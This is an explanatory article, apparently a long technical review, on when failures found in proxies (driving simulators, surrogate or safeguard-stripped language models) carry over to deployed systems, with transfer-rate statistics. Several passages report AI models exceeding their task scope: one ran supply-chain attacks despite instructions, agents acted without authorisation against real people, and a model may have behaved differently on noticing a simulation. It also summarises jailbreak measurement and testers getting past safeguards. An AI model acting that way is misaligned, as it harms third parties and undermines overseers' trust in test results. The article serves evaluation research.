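# Proxy tests and deployed systems: when failures found in simulation or on substitute models carry over

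## Proxies, deployed systems and what a found failure can show

Developers and outside researchers rarely look for an AI's failures in the exact system that people will use. They test a car's software in a simulated town, or question a language model (the kind of model behind a chatbot) without the instructions, filters and tools that surround it in the product. The system they test is a proxy, and the deployed system they want to learn about is the target. A failure in the proxy is evidence about the target only if both share whatever caused the failure.

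Testers still have good reasons to use proxies. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a company would have to drive automated cars for hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers do. Testing on closed tracks is slow too. One team needed eight people and half a day to set up a single scenario, and another half day to run it about 25 times. With language models, the reasons are more varied. Outsiders often cannot inspect the deployed model, so they study one with public weights. Government testers sometimes remove a product's safeguards to see what the underlying model can do.

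Before their track tests, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car turning right at an intersection while a pedestrian steps out, hesitates in the road and walks on. In one simulated run the pedestrian set off 10.54 seconds after the car, walked 4.50 metres and stood still for 2.67 seconds. The centre of the car came within 2.23 metres of the pedestrian, closer than the team's limit of 2.5 metres, so the driving software failed under the simulated sensor readings and car physics. The real car's laser scanner returns denser data than the simulated one, its software runs on a different computer with different timing, and a satellite-positioning error can start it from a slightly different spot. Any of these differences could remove the failure or produce a new one. The difference between what happens in simulation and in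 the corresponding real run is called the reality gap.

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, which it had examined before the public release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model attacked simulated software outside the scope of its task. The proxy differed from the target in two ways, because a simulation stood in for the internet and the model ran without the classifiers OpenAI uses to block such activity. AISI said it was "possible" that the model would attempt the same outside a simulation, but that the test's main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and acted differently because of them. It added that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to stop this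 behaviour. The test therefore gives good evidence about the model but much less about the product that customers buy.

### Falsification, step by step

The simulated pedestrian came from falsification, an automated search for an input or scenario that makes a system violate a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines this search formally. Let $x$ be a sequence of disturbances in the environment, $f$ the function that turns those disturbances into a record of what happened, and $\psi$ the requirement. Falsification looks for an $x$ such that $f(x) \notin \psi$. The method treats the system as a black box, so the tester can feed in disturbances and watch the outcome without knowing how the software works inside.

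The first step is to choose the scenario parameters, the few things that the search may vary. Fremont and colleagues chose three: the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). They fixed everything else, including the pedestrian's straight path. Some such reduction is unavoidable for a system that relies on a camera. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) point out in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* that a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3}$ different values, so a search over raw pixels would be impractical. The reduction also limits which failures the search can find, so varying three properties of one pedestrian will never reveal a failure that involves a cyclist.

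The simulator draws the scene as the car's sensors would register it, passes the readings to the driving software, moves the car as the software commands, and draws the scene again. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the car's actions change what its sensors register next. Tests using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances as a cloud of points, can instead start from recorded drives. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) altered recorded point clouds with a physical model of rain, fog and snow, and searched for weather sequences that made the software lose track of other road users or mispredict their paths. Their scenes come from real roads, which is a considerable advantage, but the recorded car's motion is fixed. If the tracker loses a vehicle, the car does not brake late, so this kind of test can find errors in tracking and prediction but not the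 collisions they might cause.

The requirement has to be precise enough for a computer to check. In the pedestrian example, the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian at every moment. Each run gets a score, usually written $\rho$, which here is the smallest distance minus 2.5. The run described above scores −0.27. But the team measured from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper and only 0.95 metres from the side, so a pedestrian who comes within 2.5 metres at the side may be in no real danger.

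The last step is to search for failures. Random sampling works when failures are common. When they are rare, an optimiser or a reinforcement-learning agent uses the score to find the runs that came closest to a violation and tries variations on them. Some methods also weigh how likely a disturbance is, so that they return plausible failures before improbable ones. Each method produces a counterexample, a concrete set of values that someone can run again. This allows a paired test, in which the tester gives the same input to both proxy and target and compares the outcomes.

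Dreossi and colleagues built their method around the difference between an error inside a system and a failure of the whole system. Their example is an emergency brake that relies on a camera and an image classifier and must keep the car more than 5 metres from any obstacle. They first search with two imaginary classifiers, one always right and one always wrong. Where the brake works with either, the classifier's mistakes do not matter. Where the outcomes differ, they look for images that the real classifier gets wrong, then check whether those mistakes bring the car too close, which many do not.

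### The layers around a deployed language model

A driving simulator replaces the world and can leave the driving software unchanged, but the usual language-model proxies replace or remove parts of the system itself. One part is the weights, the numbers that training produced. A checkpoint is one saved state of the weights, and a developer may release several under similar names. Serving software runs the weights on a company's computers and sets details such as how much randomness goes into each answer. The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places ahead of the user's words. Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen what goes in and what comes out.

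An agent, a product that carries out tasks rather than only replying, also has a scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it memory, tools and sometimes sub-agents. What a bad output can do in the world depends on the tools, such as a browser, a code interpreter or an e-mail account. Users also differ in what they ask, how often they retry and how the company treats them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes stricter refusals for users flagged as potentially high risk, and monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever the released model uses tools. The layers around the same weights can also vary with the access surface, the route by which someone reaches the model, such as a programming interface (API) or a chatbot.

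Testers commonly use three proxies. A surrogate model is a different model, usually with open weights, that they test in place of the deployed one. A stripped model is the deployed model without its system prompt, filters or other safeguards. A stand-alone model is the deployed model outside its agent scaffold, where it answers prompts instead of taking the actions it would take in the product.

| Layer | Surrogate model | Stripped model | Stand-alone model |
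|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoint | Different | Same, if the checkpoint matches | Same, if the checkpoint matches |
| Serving software | Usually the tester's own | Usually the developer's | Usually the developer's |
| System prompt | Absent or the tester's own | Absent or replaced | May remain |
| Input and output filters | Usually absent | Switched off | May remain |
| Scaffold | Usually absent | Original, substitute or none | Absent |
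| Tools | Usually absent | Real, simulated or none | Absent |
| Users | The tester | The tester | The tester |

Tests in practice mix the columns. AISI's Astra test used a stripped model that could still act, in simulated surroundings.

Testers cannot attach some layers of a deployed system to an open-weight surrogate. AISI observes that a developer who publishes weights loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, control access, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. In other tests, testers remove layers deliberately. OpenAI says AISI switched off the classifiers in one evaluation "to measure underlying capability". The scaffold a tester supplies also matters. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic conceded that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models in tasks with external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with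 OpenAI for security tests*.

Testing the whole product does not settle the matter permanently either, because the product changes. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's specialists got past the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and that OpenAI then updated the safeguards. A configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version, so AISI had tested only a proxy for the version OpenAI deployed.

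Red-teaming, the language-model counterpart of falsification, means probing a system with adversarial inputs to find those that elicit unsafe behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes harmful text from a bare model from harmful actions by an agent. Eliciting a harmful action may take a sequence of inputs across several turns and tools. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or safeguards should prevent.

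The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier, another language model or a person. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on this choice. In its example, a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke. A judge that looks only for refusals counts this as a success, whereas a person may see nothing that could do harm. A distance in metres leaves less room for such disagreement. With language models, an apparent failure can be a scoring error, even before considering whether it would carry over from the proxy to the deployed system.

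### False alarms and missed failures

Let $f_P$ and $f_T$ be what happens on the proxy and the target when both receive the same input $x$. The input is a false alarm if only $f_P$ violates the requirement, and a missed failure if only $f_T$ does.

False alarms waste effort. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe engineers chasing artefacts of the simulator instead of fixing defects in the car. A chatbot developer could likewise train a model to refuse something that the product's filters already stop, making it less useful. Missed failures produce what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, and the people harmed are those on the road or talking to the chatbot. This difference is a reason to prefer a proxy that errs towards false alarms, as long as there is time to check them all.

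Testers can easily dismiss a failure as a false alarm too early. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After further analysis, its team got past those protections by combining the flaws with a different kind of attack that hijacks the agent. The seriousness of the flaws did depend on the other protections, but CAISI had initially misjudged them.

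A single test can also err in both directions. In late 2026 AISI ran OpenAI models, without the public versions' guardrails, against a simulated company network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI acknowledges that a real intruder would face safeguards, monitoring and perhaps a security team that responds. An error in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than the researchers intended. All of this made the simulated network easier to break into than a real one. Yet AISI regards the results as a floor on what the models can do, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test may therefore overstate the danger from the public product and understate the models' abilities.

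### Three claims that need different evidence

A tester who finds a failure may want to claim that it can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or, after fixing it, that no such failure remains.

The claim that a failure can happen needs the least evidence. One counterexample is enough, provided that it recurs on the target or the tester can show that the proxy shares whatever produced it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in July in which agents, running with some safety filters off and with live internet access, acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. AISI concluded that the behaviour "was possible, sustained, and new", but added that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other contexts and that the configurations were not on public sale. The incident shows that the failure can happen in the models as AISI ran them, but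 not how often.

Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how often each situation arises. In the notation of Corso and colleagues, the probability of failure is $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}]$, where the average is over disturbances as they occur in the real environment. Falsification instead searches for disturbances that cause failure. It also tends to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), so the number of counterexamples it returns is little evidence of how often failures occur. Even plain sampling gives the failure rate on the road only if the samples resemble real road conditions. Fremont and colleagues drew their pedestrian's delays and hesitations uniformly from ranges chosen for the test, and there is no reason to expect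 real pedestrians to follow the same distributions. An attack success rate is likewise a rate over the attempts that the testers made, which may not resemble what users type.

The proxy adds a further complication. Let $t$ be the transfer rate, the share of failures found on the proxy that recur on the target, and let $m$ be the share of proxy passes that fail on the target. For the same mix of inputs, the target's failure rate is

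$$P_T = t\,P_P + m\,(1 - P_P).$$

Suppose that the proxy fails once in 1,000 runs, that half of those failures carry over to the target ($t$ = 1/2), and that one in 500 of the runs the proxy passes fails on the target ($m$ = 1/500). The target then fails about 2.5 times in 1,000 runs, and the proxy misses four fifths of those failures. The tester can learn $t$ by re-running the proxy's failures on the target, but has to re-run passes as well to learn $m$.

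Black-box testing cannot show that a system has no failures. Formal verification can, but it needs a mathematical model of the system and scales poorly. Dreossi and colleagues write of the driving systems they study that "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". Black-box testing can only bound the failure rate. If $n$ independent runs show no failure, then with 95 per cent confidence the rate is below roughly $3/n$, so 3,000 clean runs still allow a rate of one in 1,000. That bound holds only for the proxy and for the situations that the tester thought to sample. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls the second limit a coverage gap, because every benchmark fixes in advance which harms and attacks it looks for and cannot show whether they match the harms that the system produces in use.

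## Measuring how often failures carry over

Suppose a tester takes eight tests that failed on a proxy and re-runs them on the target, where five fail again, a transfer rate of 62.5 per cent. The tester also re-runs sixteen tests that the proxy passed, and the target fails ten of them, which is also 62.5 per cent. The target fails tests at the same rate whatever happened on the proxy, so the tester could have expected to find as many failures by picking tests at random.

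A transfer rate means little unless the tester also knows how often the target fails tests that the proxy passed. The tester can calculate both rates by running each test on the proxy and the target, then counting the four combinations of pass and fail.

| | Target fails | Target passes |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy fails | $a$ (failure carries over) | $b$ (false alarm) |
| Proxy passes | $c$ (missed failure) | $d$ (both pass) |

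The top row gives the transfer rate, $t = a/(a+b)$. The bottom row gives the share of proxy passes that fail on the target, $m = c/(c+d)$. To see how strongly a proxy failure points to a target failure, the tester compares the columns instead. The likelihood ratio is

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{proxy fails}\mid\text{target fails})}{P(\text{proxy fails}\mid\text{target passes})} = \frac{a/(a+c)}{b/(b+d)}.$$

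Bayes' rule explains why this ratio is useful. In odds, meaning the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing, the rule reads

$$\frac{P(\text{target fails}\mid\text{proxy fails})}{P(\text{target passes}\mid\text{proxy fails})} = LR \times \frac{P(\text{target fails})}{P(\text{target passes})}.$$

A proxy failure multiplies the odds of a target failure by $LR$. In the opening example the ratio is (5/15)/(3/9) = 1, so the odds don't change. A ratio of 10 raises odds of 1 to 100 to 1 to 10, a probability of only 9 per cent. A proxy pass multiplies the odds by $\frac{c/(a+c)}{d/(b+d)}$, and the closer this ratio is to zero, the more reassuring the pass.

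### The pedestrian tests on a real track

Fremont and colleagues recreated simulated pedestrian cases on a closed test track in Concord, California, using a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform. The car ran Apollo, the same open-source driving software as in the simulation. The track is a stand-in for public streets, so the target here is the car on the track. The team chose seven simulated cases and drove each two to five times, for 23 runs in all.

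| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Runs | 6 | 17 | 23 |

Five of the eight track runs of simulated failures were unsafe, a transfer rate of 62.5 per cent, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of simulated passes, 14 (93.3 per cent) were safe. The likelihood ratio is (5/6)/(3/17), or about 4.7, for a simulated failure and (1/6)/(14/17), or about 0.2, for a simulated pass.

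These figures are very uncertain. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval is 24 to 91 per cent for the transfer rate and 68 to 99.8 per cent for the safe cases. The usual approximation gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6 to 14 for a simulated failure and 0.03 to 1.2 for a simulated pass. The range for a pass includes 1, so on these data a simulated pass might be no evidence.

Even those intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 23 runs as independent tests. Three of the seven cases were unsafe at least once on the track, including both that failed in simulation. If simulation results were unrelated to track results, that overlap would occur by chance one time in seven. The same calculation on the 23 runs gives less than one time in a hundred. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between the two, because repeated runs of one case provide some information about that case but very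 little about the others.

How the team picked the cases also matters. About 2 per cent of its 1,294 simulated cases, roughly 26, broke the distance limit. The team took two failing cases from the main cluster of failures and skipped others with long start delays, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce. It added three marginal cases, which had passed but lay close to failures, and two robustly safe cases surrounded by other passes.

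Simulated failures made up 8 of the 23 track runs, about a third, but only 2 per cent of the simulated cases. Choosing track runs by their simulated result leaves the rows of the table usable, provided that the cases within each row are typical, but it distorts the columns and therefore the likelihood ratio. Reweighting the rows to their shares of the simulated cases, 2 and 98 per cent, raises the ratio from 4.7 to about 20 and puts the overall chance of an unsafe track run at about 8 per cent. A simulated failure raises that chance to 62.5 per cent, while a simulated pass lowers it only to 6.7 per cent. The simulator would also miss about five in six of the cases that fail on the track, because it passes nearly everything.

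Most of that 8 per cent comes from a single run. In simulation, one marginal case kept the car 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but on its first track run the gap was only 1.94 metres. This was the only missed failure in the ten runs of marginal cases, and there were none in the five runs of robustly safe cases. If most of the 1,294 cases resemble the robustly safe ones, missed failures are rarer than one in fifteen. But five runs without a missed failure are too few to rule out a rate as high as 45 per cent.

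The table also compares the verdicts of simulated and real runs, but not the causes. When Fremont and colleagues replayed the logs, they found that the collision happened because Apollo had stopped detecting the pedestrian for at least a second. In the other unsafe run of the same case, the planning software had switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking. Both runs count as failures that carried over from one simulated run, though their causes differed. To find out whether the simulator had found a real defect, a developer would have to compare the simulated and real logs.

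The track tests support the modest claim that simulation can pick out cases worth testing on a track, since two cases out of 1,294 led to a collision and four other unsafe runs. The percentages don't reliably predict results in any other scenario.

### A high transfer rate from a middling proxy

A larger comparison shows how far the transfer rate and the likelihood ratio can diverge. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used three neural networks to steer a one-sixteenth-scale car around an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated replica of it. They degraded the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. This gave 285 paired tests, each with one lap on the real track and one in the simulator. A lap counted as a failure if the car left the track, even briefly.

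The published counts allow a rough two-by-two table, because one tally has 86 simulated passes and another has 88. About 181 of the 199 simulated failures recurred on the physical car, a transfer rate of roughly 91 per cent. But the physical car failed 72 per cent of all tests, including 25 of the 86 that the simulated car passed. The likelihood ratio is about 4, slightly below the unweighted ratio from the pedestrian tests.

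The same study ran 36 paired tests with adversarial images, patterns that the team computed to make the network steer wrongly. The simulated car failed 32 of the tests, and the physical car failed 22 of those 32 and no others. About 69 per cent of the simulated failures carried over, more than in the pedestrian tests, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.4.

| Tests | Transfer rate | Proxy passes that failed on the target | All tests that failed on the target | Likelihood ratio |
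|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, pedestrian, unweighted | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 6 of 23 (26%) | 4.7 |
| Stocco and colleagues, degraded images | about 91% | 25 of 86 (29%) | 206 of 285 (72%) | about 4 |
| Stocco and colleagues, adversarial images | 22 of 32 (69%) | 0 of 4 | 22 of 36 (61%) | 1.4 |

The same simulator missed many failures with degraded images and raised many false alarms with adversarial ones, so a transfer rate measured on one kind of test should not be assumed to hold for another. Stocco and colleagues conclude that testers can run adversarial tests in the simulator alone, because the physical car did no worse than the simulated one under any attack. That seems too strong, because the simulated car failed 32 of the 36 tests. Only the other four could have revealed a missed failure, and four passes are compatible with a failure rate above 50 per cent.

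The study has two other limits. The team trained one set of networks on simulated driving and another on real driving, so the proxy differed from the target in its driving software as well as its surroundings. Each test compared only one simulated lap with one real lap, so chance differences between laps can't be separated from the reality gap.

Its most practical result concerns the bottom row, the simulated passes, which testers tend to re-run too rarely because there are so many. The team measured how unsure each network was of its steering during the simulated laps by running it repeatedly with parts switched off at random and checking how much its output varied. Of the 86 simulated passes, 42 had uncertainty above the median, and 21 of those failed on the physical car, compared with 4 of the other 44. Re-running only those 42 would have saved about 13 hours and caught 21 of the 25 missed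 failures, although the cut-off came from the same runs and might work less well on new ones.

### Simulators that change their verdict

A two-by-two table assumes that each test has one verdict on each side, but on the track the verdict could change from run to run. In five runs of one marginal case in Concord, the car's closest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

Simulator results also vary between repeated runs of the same test. Fremont and colleagues took the pedestrian's actual timings from the logs of four track runs and simulated each run five times with identical settings. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest gap between two timed paths, in metres or seconds. The simulated paths differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7 on average, but they differed more from the real path, by 5.1 to 10.9.

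Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with nothing changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, re-ran randomly generated tests in five combinations of simulator and driving software. Depending on the combination, between 1 and 74 per cent of tests passed on some runs and failed on others. Between 4 and 68 per cent showed notable changes in their score, such as the smallest distance to another car, whether or not the verdict changed. In two runs from an identical starting scene, the car hit a cyclist in one and missed the cyclist in the other. When the team ran each test several times and kept the worst result, it found 12 to 888 more failures than with single runs, partly because each test had more chances to fail.

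Some of this variation comes from bugs. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In 40 of them, the number of traffic violations changed between runs. The scenario that varied most did so because of a software fault. The car drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator running different driving software, gave the same results every time in its 200 scenarios. Repeatable results make debugging easier, but a fully repeatable simulator gives only one outcome for a situation where real runs would vary.

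Flakiness can make a faithful proxy look bad. If a proxy behaves exactly like the target, and each test makes either system fail in one run out of ten, then repeating the proxy's failures once on the target will give a measured transfer rate of only about 10 per cent. With ten runs per test on the target, about 65 per cent of the tests would fail at least once. To separate noise from a real difference, the tester can rerun the failing tests the same number of times on both systems and compare how often the failures recur.

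Researchers have tried remedies that take fewer resources. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports discarding the 1 to 5 per cent of its tests that were flaky. This makes the data more consistent, but it may remove the situations in which the car is closest to being unsafe. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running a test in two simulators and favouring the tests on which they agree. Agreement makes a fluke less likely, but both simulators may misrepresent the real world in the same way.

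Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, shorten a failing test by removing parts of it, and use repeated runs to check that the same kind of failure still occurs. In their simulations of lifts and a mobile robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. Such tests should be better candidates for an expensive run on the target, although the comparison covered only simulated runs.

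### At least once in ten, or on average

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same request can bring a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. If each answer independently has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, 392 tries give a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses 392 because of an earlier study that compared two attack methods on one open-weight model and reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The 89 per cent was the share of requests with at least one success among 392 answers, while the 31 per cent came from one answer per request, so nobody can tell from those two figures which method works better.

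Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, without any attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more varied. For 83 per cent of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success, compared with 31 per cent when each request got only one answer. The best of 17 published attack methods had reached 88 per cent on the same model, with a different judge. Many of the 160 requests were harmless, so the 83 per cent overstates the danger, but it shows how much repeating requests can raise a reported success rate.

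Two systems can also have the same average compliance rate but different at-least-once rates. Suppose one model always complies with 10 per cent of requests and never with the rest, while a second has a 10 per cent chance of complying with any request on each try. Both comply 10 per cent of the time on average. Over ten tries per request, the first complies at least once with 10 per cent of requests and the second with about 65 per cent. If one were the proxy and the other the target, a tester who compared only their averages would find no difference.

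The average success rate also can't be calculated from the at-least-once figure. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a manual check found at least one success in 100 attempts for about 21 of 50 goals (42 per cent). The success rate per answer could therefore be anywhere from about 0.42 per cent, if each of those goals had only one success, to about 42 per cent, if every attempt at them succeeded.

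The at-least-once figure is useful for testing a chatbot when someone can keep asking it, and the average is useful for estimating how often ordinary users meet a failure. Either way, the proxy and the target must get the same number of tries. A tester who asks a surrogate model 50 times, records a failure if any try produces one, and then asks the deployed model once will measure a low transfer rate even if the two models are identical. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test and reporting both the per-attempt and cumulative rates with confidence intervals, because repeated attempts are seldom independent and the formula above can therefore give misleading results.

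The judge's errors can also create a gap between the measured failure rates of two systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge scores both with 80 per cent accuracy. On one system it catches 76 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the harmless ones. On the other it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent. The measured rates of harmful answers are therefore 46 and 60 per cent, although the true rates are equal. A proxy and a target that refuse in different styles could easily produce such a difference, so a tester should check the judge by hand on answers from both.

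### How many runs it takes

For CARLA-style tests, Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking at least 30 scenarios, with ten runs each, before the main experiment. Thirty scenarios take about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes. Ten runs are enough to expose an erratic test but can miss a rare failure, because a test that fails one run in ten will pass all ten about a third of the time.

Measuring transfer takes longer because the runs have to happen on the target. To know a transfer rate of around 60 per cent to within 10 points either way, a tester needs about 90 different failures. At the Concord team's rate of 25 runs per half-day, that is nearly four half-days of driving, not counting repeats or changes of scenario. Measuring the failures that the proxy misses takes far more runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one proxy pass in 500 fails on the target, a tester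 needs about 1,500 re-runs without a failure, or 60 half-days on the track. Some testers therefore combine a few target runs with many proxy runs in one estimate. With a language model, the same 1,500 re-runs may take only an afternoon, provided that the developer gives the tester access to the system that customers use.

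## Which parts of a driving simulator must be faithful

A two-by-two table comparing simulated and real runs of the same test records whether their results disagree, but not why. A driving simulator models the scene, the sensors, the car's motion and the other road users, and any of these models may be wrong. Some errors don't affect the test's result, but others can reverse it even when they are small.

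Fidelity is how accurately a proxy reproduces the properties of the target that matter to a given claim, so a simulator's fidelity depends on the claim being tested. The same simulator may be good enough to test whether a car can steer around an obstacle it has detected, but useless for testing whether the car will detect the obstacle.

Researchers divide the reality gap into perception, actuation and behaviour gaps. The perception gap is the difference between what simulated and real sensors register in the same scene. The actuation gap is the difference between how the simulated and real vehicles move in response to the same commands. The behaviour gap is the difference in what the driving system does, such as the path it takes or whether it hits something. The perception and actuation gaps are errors in the simulator that may cause a behaviour gap.

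### Four ways to test one small car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to separate these gaps by replacing simulated parts with real ones, a few at a time. A small model car with a camera and a LiDAR-like depth sensor drove around indoor tracks a few metres across, and they built a simulated copy of the car and the rooms. Motion-capture cameras tracked the real car's position 100 times a second, with an average error of less than a millimetre.

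| Test mode | What the driving system receives | What it drives |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Simulated sensor data | Simulated car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated sensor data | Real car |
| Mixed reality | Real sensor data with simulated obstacles added | Real car |
| Real run | Real sensor data | Real car |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop mode, the real car moves around a room while its driving system receives images from the simulator, which keeps the simulated car in the same position as the real one. Mixed reality uses the live sensor data instead. Software draws a simulated obstacle over the live camera picture. For the depth sensor, it compares the real and simulated distances at each pixel and keeps the shorter one, as if the obstacle stood in the room.

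The team tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a single neural network, trained on about 180,000 images from 50 real laps, that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system has separate parts for grouping nearby LiDAR points into obstacles, planning a path around them, and controlling the car's steering and speed. Each system ran unchanged on the same computer in all four modes. This removes a weakness of the comparison by Stocco and colleagues, whose simulated and physical cars used separately trained networks.

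The tests used three courses. The easy course had two obstacles on straight stretches, where the car had time to react. The hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The third course was in a larger room with a more cluttered background, a different floor and narrower lane markings, none of which had appeared in the end-to-end system's training images. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

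| System and course | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

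Pure simulation matched the real result in three of the six rows, but nothing failed in any mode in those rows. All five simulated failures occurred on a course that the real car completed every time, and all seven real failures occurred on courses that the simulated car completed every time, so the transfer rate is zero. The likelihood ratio is also zero, which taken literally would mean that a simulated failure proves the real car is safe, but six rows are too few to support that conclusion.

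Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using the real vehicle and mixed reality to replay critical cases and failures found in simulation. In their own experiment, replaying only the failures would have exposed one false alarm, on the end-to-end system's hard course, and missed all seven real failures.

### Where the wrong results came from

The end-to-end system's hard course gives the clearest evidence that the simulated images, not the simulated car's motion, caused the false alarm. The system still failed all five runs when the real car replaced the simulated one. When real images replaced the simulated ones, with no other change except how the obstacles were drawn, it had no failures. Chance alone would produce a split of five failures to none less than one time in a hundred.

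The simulated camera images looked quite different from real ones, scoring 0.21 on a standard measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical. Mixed-reality images scored 0.93, which is unsurprising because most of a mixed-reality image is the real image. The score doesn't show whether a simulated test will wrongly pass or wrongly fail a system. With the same camera simulation, the end-to-end system failed on the hard course, where the real car was safe, and passed in the second room, where the real car left its lane in all three runs.

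The team thinks the system failed in the second room because the room looked unfamiliar, and that the simulated version didn't reveal this because it left out the changes in the real surroundings. This is plausible, but the team didn't test it. Such an explanation is hard to test in an end-to-end system, which has no point between the camera and the steering where someone could insert a correct answer and see whether the failure disappears.

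In the modular system, the team could switch off obstacle detection and give the planner the obstacles' true positions instead. When they did, the real car completed all eight runs on the hard course, up from four with its own sensor. The simulated car completed all eight either way. True positions also brought the simulated and real paths closer together, from 1.37 metres apart to 0.25, by a measure that roughly captures the widest gap between two paths. The failures therefore came from perception. The real system detected obstacles too late on the bend, and the simulated sensor data were too clean to reveal the problem.

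There were few real runs, though. If the true positions had made no difference, the four failures in 16 real runs would all fall in the same group, either with or without them, about one time in 13. Eight runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 31 per cent. The true positions may also have helped the planner more than a perfect sensor would, because the tracking system locates an obstacle around a bend before the car's own sensor could detect it. Even so, the explanation fits the mixed-reality runs, where real LiDAR data brought the failures back.

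The way those failures happened is better evidence for mixed reality than the matching count. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent, so the true rates could easily differ even though the counts are equal. But in both modes the car hit an obstacle twice and left its lane twice, and it hit the obstacle at the same place. Neither of the two vehicle-in-the-loop failures matched these, since one involved a different obstacle and in the other the car left its lane on a different stretch of track.

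No mode combined real sensing with simulated motion, so the experiment cannot show whether the sensing errors would cause the same failures in a simulated car. If they would, testers might not need a real car.

### Large errors that changed nothing

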